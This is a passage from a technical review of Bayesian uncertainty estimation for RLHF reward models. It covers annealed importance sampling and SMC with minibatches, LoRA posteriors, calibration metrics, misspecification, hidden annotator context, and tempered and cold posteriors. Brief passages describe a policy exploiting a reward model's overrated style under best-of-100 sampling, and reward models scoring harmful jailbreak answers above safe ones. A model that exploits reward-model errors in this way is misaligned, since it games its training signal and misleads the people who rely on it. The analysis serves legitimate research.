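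(1/Λ) · (1 + εG/2) / (1 − εΛ/2).

The correct variance is 1/Λ. For n comparisons and batches of size b, G is about nΛ/b near the peak of the likelihood. With 40,000 comparisons, batches of 500 and a moderate step size of ε = 0.1/Λ, the variance is 5.3 times too large, almost entirely because of the minibatches. The transitions no longer leave the tempered posterior unchanged, so the reversals in Neal's proof are not proper probability distributions, and the proof no longer guarantees that the weights are correct.

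Smaller steps reduce the error but slow the sampler down. Keeping the minibatch error to 10% requires lowering ε to 0.0025/Λ, and the chain then needs about 400 steps to become nearly independent of its starting point. Those steps use 200,000 comparisons, or five passes through the data. A full-batch chain with a similar total error also needs about five passes, so minibatches save no computation in this example.

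Minibatch gradients are much more useful early in the annealing path, where the inverse temperature β is small. When the step size is scaled to match the wider distribution, the minibatch error is proportional to βn/b, where βn is the effective data size and b is the batch size. The error is only about 4% at β = 0.01, compared with 400% at β = 1.

The weights are more fragile. A minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of the log-likelihood, but the weight uses its exponential. If the estimate has Gaussian noise with variance τ², then for a temperature step Δβ the expected factor is

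(correct factor) × exp(Δβ² τ² / 2).

The bias does not cancel between runs, because τ² differs between parameter settings. It favours settings that fit some comparisons very well and others badly, because their τ² is larger.

The noise also makes the weights uneven. Suppose losses on individual comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.5. With batches of 500, τ² is 800,000. If each run drew a fresh batch at every step of the well-spaced schedule of 42,000 temperatures, the noise would add about 87 to the log-weight variance and reduce the effective sample size by a factor of e⁸⁷. Giving every run the same batch at each step would cancel some of the noise, but in the 1,000-parameter example the rest would still add about 17 to the variance and reduce the effective sample size by a factor of more than 20 million.

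### Stochastic-gradient AIS

Cameron and colleagues avoid noisy weights by changing the path. Their method adds the data in chunks and anneals only the newest one. The intermediate distributions are

p(θ) · p(earlier data | θ) · p(new chunk | θ)^β.

Increasing β changes only the last factor, so the method can compute the weight exactly from one chunk. The transitions still depend on the earlier data, and the method runs them on minibatches with a stochastic version of HMC that includes friction and added noise. An adaptive rule picks each β to keep the effective sample size near a target. Once there is plenty of earlier data, a new chunk changes the posterior only a little, so it needs few temperatures. The method would suit preference data that arrive in batches.

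The method was tested on simulated data with up to a million observations, using ten particles and minibatches of 500. On a linear regression with six parameters, it was 25 times faster than ordinary AIS, and its log marginal likelihood was within about 0.1% of the exact value. On a logistic regression with 44 parameters, the model closest to a linear reward head, its result differed by 0.6% from that of nested sampling, another method for estimating marginal likelihoods.

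These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because if the log marginal likelihood is about −1 per observation, an error of 0.1% at a million observations is 1,000 nats. The test is also a poor measure of the posterior's width, which a reward model's uncertainty depends on. For a parameter with a Fisher information of 0.25 per observation, their default settings should give a posterior standard deviation of roughly 0.022 at a million observations, instead of the correct 0.002. With 44 such parameters, the extra spread would raise the average loss by only about 0.003 per observation, which would be hard to detect in their comparison.

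Smaller steps would reduce this error, but when Cameron and colleagues made the steps smaller without taking more of them, the estimates got worse and took longer, apparently because the particles equilibrated more slowly. They also state that the method has the same difficulties as AIS with local modes, high dimension and abrupt changes along the path.

### Sequential Monte Carlo on trained networks

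In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied an SMC sampler with minibatch gradients to image classifiers. When they raised β adaptively from 0 to 1, the effective sample size consistently fell to 1. They therefore fixed β at the reciprocal of the training set size, which replaces the summed log-likelihood with its average. They call this a cold posterior, although a β far below 1 makes it very warm. For the larger networks, they started the sampler from trained parameters, used five or ten particles, and collected parameter settings over the second half of 50 iterations.

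They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | Single trained network | SMC | Deep ensemble, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 90.7% | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 71.6% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 calibration error | 0.195 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

SMC had the best calibration on both datasets, but the ensemble was more accurate. SMC's advantage in calibration was larger when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on a different collection of similar images, where the calibration error was 0.075 for SMC and 0.208 for the ensemble.

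It is doubtful that these samples come from the stated posterior. The standard SMC update, which the same group gives in a later paper, is

wₖ = wₖ₋₁ · [π(θₖ) / π(θₖ₋₁)] · [backward transition density / forward transition density],

where π is the unnormalised target. If the target stays fixed and the transitions leave it unchanged, the right choice of backward transition makes the two ratios cancel, and the weights do not change at all. The 2025 paper instead uses

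wₖ = wₖ₋₁ · p(D | θₖ)^β.

This update multiplies in the likelihood at every step and never divides out the previous value. A particle that did not move for 50 steps would have its likelihood counted 50 more times. Repeating the update indefinitely favours the particles with the highest likelihood, as an optimiser would.

The effective sample size of 1 is therefore weak evidence against tempering. If the adaptive runs used the same update with 25 evenly spaced temperatures, the weights would raise the likelihood to a total power of 13 instead of 1. Two particles whose summed losses differed by 10 would then differ in weight by a factor of e¹³⁰. But the correct update might have failed too. The Gaussian formula implies that an SMC sampler needs about 3,400 temperatures for a network with 270,000 parameters, roughly the size of ResNet-20, if the posterior narrows as much as in the earlier example.

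The fixed temperature raises another problem. With β at 1/45,000, the target is about as informative as an ordinary posterior from a single image, so typical samples would be close to samples from the prior and would classify images badly. Millard and colleagues' networks were still over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, so they cannot have reached equilibrium. Validation loss could also get worse in long runs, so the researchers stopped sampling early. With a valid sampler and a good target, longer runs should help. The experiment does show that moving briefly away from a trained solution and averaging the networks found on the way can improve calibration a lot, but the improvement can't be credited to an accurate posterior.

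The later paper, *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (Millard, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), uses the standard update and studies how to introduce the data. The best compromise used a small batch for the first 90% of the iterations and the full dataset for the rest. On handwritten digits with an HMC-based sampler, this took 26 minutes instead of nearly three hours, and accuracy was 97.8% instead of 98.0%. A scheme closer to Cameron and colleagues', which tempers each new batch, took over two hours and reached 97.7%. The networks had fewer than 100,000 parameters. The published comparison covers loss, accuracy and running time, but not whether the weights stayed even or the predictions were calibrated.

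### Low-rank adapters

For language models, sampling only a small set of added parameters can shrink the problem. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. According to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, a posterior over the adapter is far more tractable than one over the full network.

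The number of adapter weights is still large for a sampler, since a language model has many such matrices. *C-LoRA* (2025) describes Markov chain Monte Carlo over millions of adapter weights as too computationally demanding. As a practical compromise, it describes fitting an independent Gaussian to each entry of A during training while learning only a single value for each entry of B. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) runs Langevin chains over adapters, with a gradient estimator and step size designed for minibatch noise that is sometimes extreme. Langevin sampling is therefore possible at this scale, but the method must still prevent noisy gradients from distorting the spread of the samples.

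Adapters are singular models too. For any invertible 8 × 8 matrix M, replacing B by BM and A by M⁻¹A leaves the correction unchanged, which creates a 64-dimensional valley. This valley barely reduces the learning coefficient λ below d/2. If the data determine every entry of the correction and the best correction has the full rank of 8, λ is 32,736 and d/2 is 32,768. The reduction is greater when the adapter's rank exceeds that of the best correction. For a rank-1 adapter on the same matrix, when the best correction is zero, λ is 2,048 and d/2 is 4,096.

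With λ = 32,736 and the same narrowing as in the Gaussian example, AIS would need about 2.8 million temperatures for one rank-8 adapter, and an SMC sampler about 1,700. Both figures are probably too high, because 40,000 comparisons can constrain at most 40,000 directions of the adapter, many of them only weakly. The posterior stays roughly as wide as the prior in the remaining directions. If those directions affect the rewards of new responses, the estimated uncertainty will depend heavily on the prior, however well the sampler works.

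## When an accurate posterior is still miscalibrated

Even if AIS returned exact draws from a reward model's posterior, the posterior's 90% intervals could still miss the true reward far more than 10% of the time. Calibration is an average over some set of cases, and an exact posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated only over cases drawn from the model's own prior and likelihood.

### Three kinds of calibration

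The automatic guarantee of calibration applies to simulated labellers. If we repeatedly draw a true reward function from the prior, simulate labels with the Bradley-Terry model, and compute the exact posterior, the 90% interval for a given reward gap will contain the true gap 90% of the time. This is because p(θ)p(D | θ) = p(D)p(θ | D), so for any given dataset the true parameters and a posterior draw have the same distribution.

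Simulation-based calibration checking uses this fact to test samplers, and it could expose an AIS program that computes its weights incorrectly. But a sampler that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass, as *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) points out. The usual check averages over every dataset the prior allows, and most of these look nothing like the real one, so Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, use the posterior from the real data as the prior for the simulations. Both versions simulate the labels from the model, so neither can reveal that real people choose differently than the model assumes.

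Another kind of calibration measures how often the interval would contain a fixed true reward if developers collected the dataset repeatedly. For example, a reward gap might have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data might measure it with Gaussian error of the same standard deviation. The exact 90% interval then contains the true gap 98% of the time if the gap is 0, 63% if it is 2, and 25% if it is 3. Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 90%, but that doesn't help a developer whose labellers have a gap of 3. With 100 times as much data, coverage at 3 rises to 89%. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem shows that this improvement holds more generally, provided the model is correct.

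The third kind of calibration is agreement with held-out preferences. Gleave and Irving's reward models were well calibrated in this sense. Developers can check it with real labels, even though they can't observe the true reward. But it is a weak test of the posterior's spread, because a wide posterior and a narrow one can give the same preference probability.

### Measuring agreement with preferences

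The expected calibration error (ECE) groups comparisons into bins by predicted probability and averages the discrepancies:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin) × |observed frequency − mean prediction|.

*RewardUQ* extends this to uncertainty intervals. From an interval for each response's reward, it computes the lowest plausible preference probability:

lower bound = σ(lowest reward of response 1 − highest reward of response 2).

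The bound calibration error then groups comparisons by this lower bound:

sum over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin) × max(mean lower bound − observed frequency, 0).

The test set includes every comparison in both orders, with opposite labels, so the corresponding error for upper bounds is the same. This metric penalises only bounds that are too tight. An interval from 0 to 1 for every preference probability would get a perfect score of zero, so it is also important to count how often the model is confident. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two reward intervals do not overlap, and counts right and wrong confident predictions separately.

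The ECE and the bound calibration error can both be small while the model is badly wrong about a rare kind of response. Suppose a test set has 10,000 comparisons, and 100 of them involve an unusual style that the model overrates. The model gives the unusual response a 95% chance of winning, with a lower bound of 90%, but labellers choose it only 20% of the time. Another 1,900 comparisons have the same prediction and lower bound, and for those 95% is exactly right. The observed frequency in the bin of all 2,000 is 91.25%. If all the other predictions are perfect, the ECE is only 0.0075. The bound calibration error is zero, because 91.25% is above the lower bound of 90%.

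A policy optimised against this reward model would quickly exploit the error. If each response has a 1% chance of having the unusual style, and the model scores such responses above all others, best-of-100 sampling selects one 63% of the time.

### Concentration when the model is wrong

If no parameter setting reproduces how people choose, the posterior usually still concentrates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that, under regularity conditions, it shrinks onto the setting θ* whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data. For a reward model, θ* is the setting with the lowest expected training loss. For large n,

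posterior ≈ Normal(θ̂, H⁻¹/n), while the sampling variance of θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n.

Here θ̂ is the peak of the likelihood, H is the average curvature of the loss per comparison at θ*, and J is the variance of the loss gradient across comparisons. If the model is correct, H equals J, so the two variances are equal. Otherwise the posterior can be too narrow or too wide, even as a measure of uncertainty about θ*.

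Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a Gaussian model that assumes observations have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, a 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 67% of the time, however much data there is. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the interval almost always contains the true mean.

Preference data have a similar problem when each annotator labels many comparisons. Suppose 40 annotators label 1,000 comparisons each, and the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit of detail. On average the annotators choose the more detailed response half the time, but their individual rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A likelihood that treats all 40,000 labels as independent gives the weight on detail a posterior standard deviation of 0.01. The estimate's standard deviation across groups of 40 annotators would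 be about 0.07, so a 90% interval would contain the population's value only about 18% of the time. More labels from the same annotators would narrow the posterior but barely reduce the error.

Tempering the likelihood could widen such a posterior but would not correct a wrong centre. Suppose the reward model's only input is the length of an answer. Three answers have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and everyone ranks the longest first, the shortest second and the middle one last, because the middle one contains a mistake. People prefer the longer answer in two of the three possible comparisons, so the best-fitting weight on length is positive, at 0.76. With this weight, the model predicts that 68% of people prefer length 2 to length 1, although nobody does. The posterior standard deviation of the weight is about 0.10 after 300 comparisons and 0.01 after 30,000, so more data narrow the posterior around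 a weight that ranks these two answers in the wrong order.

This can happen with richer features too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that a linear reward fitted to complete preference data can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem applies to the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses.

### Annotators who want different things

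*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority would benefit enormously from the information.

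Suppose 80% of users choose the answer that omits the grant and 20% choose the answer that mentions it. The reward gap for mentioning the grant converges to log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, even if mentioning it is much better on average.

| Comparisons | Posterior standard deviation of the gap | Standard deviations below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 0.125 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 55 |

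This posterior passes the usual tests, since it correctly predicts that 20% of new users will choose the answer with the grant, and its intervals have the right coverage for the log odds of that choice. The error is treating those log odds as the average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. However, when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

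They also tested for the problem on real preference data. In one half of the dataset, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

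They address this by predicting a distribution of scores for each response, which represents how the score varies with the hidden context. Ranking responses by the first percentile of this distribution reduced the failure rate of one version from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The distribution would stay wide even with unlimited data, because it measures variation that the posterior over a Bradley-Terry reward leaves out.

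Single comparisons from anonymous annotators are not enough to recover the different groups. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identification requires rankings of at least three responses. In either case, the dataset has to record which choices came from the same person.

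### The answer depends on which responses people compare

When the preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry, θ* depends on the mix of responses in the dataset. This happens because, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows, the best unrestricted reward reproduces each response's average win rate against responses drawn from that mix. Halpern and colleagues add that this reward ranks responses by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

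In this example, 20 annotators rank three answers. Ten rank them A, B, C; seven rank them B, C, A; two rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them B, A, C. Then 60% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer A to C. The table shows the results of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to two datasets. A and B are equally common in both, and the datasets differ only in how common C is. Win rates count drawing the same answer twice as half a win.

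| Share of answers that are C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Reward of A minus reward of B | Posterior standard deviation, 30,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 55% | 60% | −0.22 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 55% | 47% | 0.32 | 0.013 |

The same people produce opposite rankings of A and B, and each posterior is more than ten standard deviations from zero. Answer B does well in the first dataset mainly because it beats C so often. If a policy learned to avoid C, new comparisons of its answers would reverse the ranking it was trained on.

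The mix can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. If the language model that writes the candidates produces many paraphrases of C, each paraphrase counts as an extra opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but developers have to decide which responses count as similar.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Even a correct model leaves some features of the reward undetermined, because several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). The simplest example is a constant added to every score for a prompt, which cancels out of reward gaps.

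Models that give each response its own variance have a further ambiguity. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which people's rewards for a response follow a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes no preference probability, but it can change which response a variance penalty favours. Suppose two responses have means of 1 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting half the variance gives 0.875 and 0.795, so the first response scores higher. If all four numbers are ten times as large, the results are −2.5 and 7.5, and the second scores higher. Fang and colleagues prove that the scale can be fixed with two extra labels per response, which record whether the response clears a low and a high quality threshold.

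Some features never vary independently in the data, which is a more serious problem for optimisation. Suppose a linear head has one weight for accuracy and one for detail, each with a prior standard deviation of 1. In all 40,000 training comparisons, one response is better by 1 on both features, and labellers are split almost evenly. The data determine the sum of the weights to within about 0.01 but contain no information about their difference.

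Now the policy produces a response that scores 1 higher on detail and 1 lower on accuracy than the alternative. The reward gap between the two responses is the difference between the weights, which has a posterior standard deviation of 1.41, the same as in the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight, the posterior standard deviation of the gap would have been 0.14, and the developers could not tell which value is right from any number of similar comparisons.

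A prior on the linear head cannot help if the frozen network lacks the relevant features. If the network represents a correct citation and an invented one identically, the head always gives both responses the same reward, and the posterior is certain that the difference is zero. If the inner layers are given a prior too, the network can represent the distinction, but the prior then covers millions of weights, and few developers could say what it implies about the reward of an unusual response.

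### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) treat a narrowing posterior as evidence that ambiguity about the reward has fallen. They use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a distribution over reward functions from behaviour. They trained six small language models (70 million to about 1 billion parameters) to produce less toxic text, with an existing toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

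For each prompt, they treated the trained model's output as preferred to the original model's. They fitted a linear head on frozen features, using a Bradley-Terry likelihood and a Gaussian prior, and approximated the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The data came in five equal rounds, and each round's posterior was the prior for the next.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, a measure of its volume, fell in every round. The median entropy of the predicted preferences fell from about 0.2 in the first round to nearly zero by the third, while accuracy and calibration improved. When the researchers optimised the language model against the mean reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, the text stayed fluent, and toxicity fell about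 as much as with the true classifier.

The fall in volume is much weaker evidence than these policy results. In this model, each comparison adds p(1 − p)x², averaged over the approximate posterior, to the precision of a weight. This quantity is never negative, so the volume cannot increase if the optimisation converges. An expanding posterior therefore cannot flag conflicting data, contrary to Bou and colleagues' suggestion. Conflicting labels push p towards 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, so random labels would shrink the posterior faster than consistent ones.

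The independent Gaussians can also hide the ambiguity that the audit is meant to find. In the example with accuracy and detail, they would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the difference between the weights would have a standard deviation of 0.014 instead of the correct 1.41. Exact sampling would fix this error, but neither method corrects the centre if the model is wrong. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that approximate posteriors of this general type, like exact ones, centre on the setting with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

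Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a response's reward and the response's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation is built into the model, because a weight's posterior variance is roughly inversely proportional to how much its feature varied in the training comparisons, and the distance measure rescales features in a similar way. The correlation shows that the variance identifies unusual responses, but testing calibration requires comparing the variance with the actual error in the reward. The policy experiments do not make that comparison either, because they used only the posterior mean. They show that the mean reward improved with more data. The researchers could have used the toxicity classifier to measure the errors directly.

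## Tempered posteriors as uncertainty estimates in themselves

If the posterior is too narrow because the preference model is wrong, developers could report another distribution on the annealing path. AIS gives weighted samples at every β, so one set of runs can estimate a reward gap under thousands of tempered posteriors. So far these samples have only been used to estimate the posterior at β = 1. Under mild conditions on the tails of the prior and likelihood, a posterior average varies so smoothly with β that its values on any interval of β determine its value at 1. Xi and colleagues use this by fitting a smooth curve through the estimates from an SMC run and reading off the value at β = 1. Their method can reduce sampling error but still estimates the ordinary posterior, whereas reporting the distribution at another β changes what is being estimated.

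### The case for a warm posterior

In the example with 40 annotators, the posterior standard deviation of the weight on detail was 0.01, but the estimate varied by about 0.07 from one group of annotators to another. At β = 0.02, the tempered posterior has a standard deviation of 0.07, and its 90% interval contains the population's value about 90% of the time, up from 18% without tempering. This tempering gives the 40,000 labels the weight of 800, or 20 per annotator.

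A warm posterior also takes less computation. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 parameters, a well-spaced AIS run needs about 14,000 temperatures to reach β = 0.02, compared with 42,000 to reach β = 1.

When there are several modes, though, tempering moves probability between them as well as widening the posterior. In Neal's two-mode example, the narrow mode holds two thirds of the probability at β = 1 but only about 15% at β = 0.5. If the first parameter is the difference in reward between two responses, its mean changes from −0.33 to about 0.70, so the tempered posterior favours the other response.

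AIS also estimates the normalising constant Z(β) at each temperature, but we cannot use these estimates to choose β. The probability of a set of labels is at most 1, so raising it to a smaller power never lowers it, and Z(β) is therefore largest at β = 0.

### Generalised Bayes

Generalised Bayes treats β as a learning rate, which controls how strongly the data change the prior. It uses the same formula as the tempered posterior, except that any loss that adds up over the data can replace the summed training loss. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, summarise the argument for not fixing β in advance. When the model is wrong, the target is the θ that minimises the expected loss. Doubling the loss doesn't change that θ, so the definition of the target gives no reason to prefer β = 1.

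The earlier formula for the mean of n Gaussian observations shows what β does to the width. The tempered posterior's precision is 1/σ₀² + βn/σ², where σ₀ is the prior standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation that the model assumes for the observations. When the data dominate, the prior term is negligible and the posterior standard deviation is σ/√(βn). The width of an interval is therefore proportional to 1/√β. If the observations really have standard deviation σ*, the sample mean varies by σ*/√n. Setting the two equal gives

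β = (σ/σ*)².

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, so this gives β = 1/4. Tempering by that amount doubles the width of the 95% interval and raises its coverage from 67% to 95%.

The square-root rule fails once the prior matters. With 100 observations, σ = 1 and σ₀ = 1, lowering β to 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of the predicted 1. It also moves the posterior mean halfway from the sample mean to the prior mean.

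### Tuning β for coverage

Nobody knows σ* in practice, so β has to be estimated. Generalised posterior calibration, which Syring and Martin introduced in 2019, does this with the bootstrap:

1. Create many new datasets by resampling the original observations with replacement.
2. Compute an interval from each dataset's tempered posterior at the current β.
3. Count how often these intervals contain the estimate from the original data.
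4. Lower β if this happens too rarely, raise it if it happens too often, and repeat.

Wu and Martin compared this calibration method with three others. One of them, SafeBayes, predicts each observation using the posterior from the earlier ones, and picks the β between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest total loss. In the Gaussian example, calibration kept 95% coverage across the whole range of errors in σ, while the coverage of SafeBayes and one other method fell well below 95% when the error was large. Calibration was also the most reliable method overall, although Wu and Martin note that there is no formal proof that it is valid.

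Their logistic regression test is closer to a reward model. They estimated how much a medical measurement must improve for half of patients to say a treatment worked, using a logistic curve when the true curve had a different shape. With a mild error in the curve, coverage was reasonable but got worse as the sample grew, because the interval narrowed around an estimate that was in the wrong place. With larger errors, none of the methods came close to the stated coverage.

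Calibration needs a posterior for every bootstrap dataset at every candidate β. Tanaka (2024) points out in *Generalized Posterior Calibration via Sequential Monte Carlo Sampler* that the learning rate and the inverse temperature are the same quantity. His method gives each bootstrap dataset its own set of particles and moves them from one β to the next, instead of starting again each time.

Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, goes further by reusing a single set of posterior draws. The method represents each bootstrap dataset as a set of random weights on the observations, then uses importance weights to adjust the draws to match. On a regression with four coefficients and 100 observations, it took 1.1 seconds, compared with 15.3 for Tanaka's method and 53.5 for the original. All three had coverage between 95% and 97%.

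The shortcut probably won't extend to a reward head. Each bootstrap dataset moves the posterior by roughly one standard deviation in every direction. For a Gaussian with d parameters, a shift of that size typically cuts the effective sample size by a factor of about e^d. This factor is about 55 for four parameters and more than 10²²⁰ for 512. A reward head would need separate annealing for each bootstrap dataset, as in Tanaka's method.

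The resampling also has to reproduce the source of error. In the annotator example, resampling individual comparisons would give β ≈ 1 because it treats the labels as independent, while resampling whole annotators would give β ≈ 0.02. Sugasawa's version for grouped data would also leave out that source of error, because it reweights observations within each group but does not resample the groups.

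### Why one number is not enough

For a regular model and a large dataset, tempering changes the posterior covariance from H⁻¹/n to H⁻¹/(βn), while the estimate's actual covariance is H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. A single β can make the tempered and actual covariances equal only if J is a multiple of H. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) calls this kind of condition a generalised information equality and notes that, without it, tuning can at best give intervals that are too wide for some parameters.

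Suppose the 40 annotators disagree about detail but all value accuracy equally. For correct coverage, the weight on detail needs β = 0.02 and the weight on accuracy needs β = 1. With β = 0.033, the 90% intervals have an average coverage of 90%, but coverage is 80% for detail and nearly 100% for accuracy, whose interval is more than five times too wide. Sugasawa's method averages coverage over parameters, and he warns that the average can hide such differences. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports a similar difference in one simulation setting with 500 observations, where a calibrated posterior's 95% intervals covered two parameters 94% and 95% of the time but the interaction between them only 89% of the time.

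The same limitation applies across inputs. Where the data dominate the prior, lowering β multiplies the variance of every reward gap by the same factor, without changing how comparisons rank by uncertainty. Setting β = 1/4 therefore has the same effect as making the variance penalty four times as strong. Tempering the likelihood has no effect where the data are uninformative. For example, if accuracy and detail always vary together in training, the difference between their weights has a standard deviation of 1.41 at every β.

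### Networks that predict better when cold

Experiments with neural networks often favour the opposite adjustment, a cold posterior, which is sharper than the ordinary one. This literature usually defines temperature as T = 1/β, so a cold posterior has T below 1. Some papers use the words the other way round. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) calls the power itself the temperature, so its low temperatures flatten the likelihood, and Millard and colleagues describe their very flat target as cold.

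Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, named the cold posterior effect. They sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images and of a text classifier on film reviews. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained normally. For the image classifier, accuracy and loss improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the averaged predictions were still better than the single network's at T = 0.0001. Calibration error also improved. The text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing attention to it, at least one because of a programming mistake.

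Wenzel and colleagues temper the whole posterior, prior included:

(p(θ) p(D | θ))^(1/T).

The geometric path tempers only the likelihood, so continuing an ordinary run past β = 1 would give a different distribution from the cold posterior, which also tempers the prior. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T, so an annealing run could reach the cold posterior by starting from this narrower prior and continuing to β = 1/T.

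The choice between cooling the whole posterior and cooling only the likelihood matters most for unfamiliar responses. In the example where accuracy and detail always vary together, cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.0001 would reduce the standard deviation of the difference between the weights from 1.41 to 0.014. This would suggest near certainty about a trade-off on which the reward model has no data. Cooling only the likelihood would leave the standard deviation at 1.41.

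### Explanations for the effect

One explanation is that the likelihood undercounts the evidence in selected labels. Suppose a dataset keeps a comparison only if three labellers independently agree. Each retained label then represents three matching choices. If one such choice has probability p, all three have probability p³, so β = 3 would count them correctly. (The discarded comparisons also carry evidence, and ignoring them exaggerates the reward gaps.) Preference datasets that drop disputed pairs could produce this effect.

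Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, also changes what the likelihood means. Izmailov and colleagues found that their networks did not need cold posteriors, which sometimes made predictions worse, and attributed the cold posterior effect largely to augmentation. But augmentation cannot be the only cause, because *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own.

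Evidence from reinforcement learning supports the case against the usual Gaussian prior. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) trained networks without data augmentation to predict the value of actions in simple games. Performance improved as the temperature fell, even on a task that requires exploration, where underestimating uncertainty ought to hurt. The trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and performance improved with a Laplace prior, which allows for more large weights. Statistical tests also rejected the Gaussian likelihood.

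Approximate inference is another possible cause. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear regression with equal prior variances, approximating the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight overestimates the average predictive variance on inputs like the training data, even when the model is correct. The accuracy and detail example has the same structure. The approximation doubles the variance of the sum of the two weights, which determines the training comparisons, and makes the variance of their difference about 10,000 times too small. Matching the exact posterior requires T = 0.5 for a familiar comparison and T ≈ 10,000 for one that trades accuracy against detail. In the paper's experiments on real regression datasets, familiar inputs likewise needed temperatures below 1,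 and unfamiliar ones often needed temperatures above 1.

Wenzel and colleagues doubted that poor sampling explained their results, because their diagnostics looked good and T = 1 was best on synthetic data drawn from the model. But the stated temperature of a minibatch sampler can be misleading. In the earlier Langevin example, minibatch noise made the variance 5.3 times too large at T = 1, and the variance would still be 4.2 times too large at T = 0.

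*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a misspecified model produces the cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data too loosely. This would explain why a misspecified model can need a warm posterior in one problem and a cold one in another. The various causes are compatible, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that the effect still has no complete explanation.

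### Priors and inference methods compared

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026), Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin directly compared the influence of the prior with that of the inference method. They used three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10), four families of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They tempered the whole posterior, left out data augmentation and ran each configuration with three random seeds.

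The choice of prior family made little difference to accuracy or to the response to temperature. The inference method mattered much more:

| Inference method | Effect of cooling | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians (two methods) | Large improvement | Weakest, even at the best temperature |
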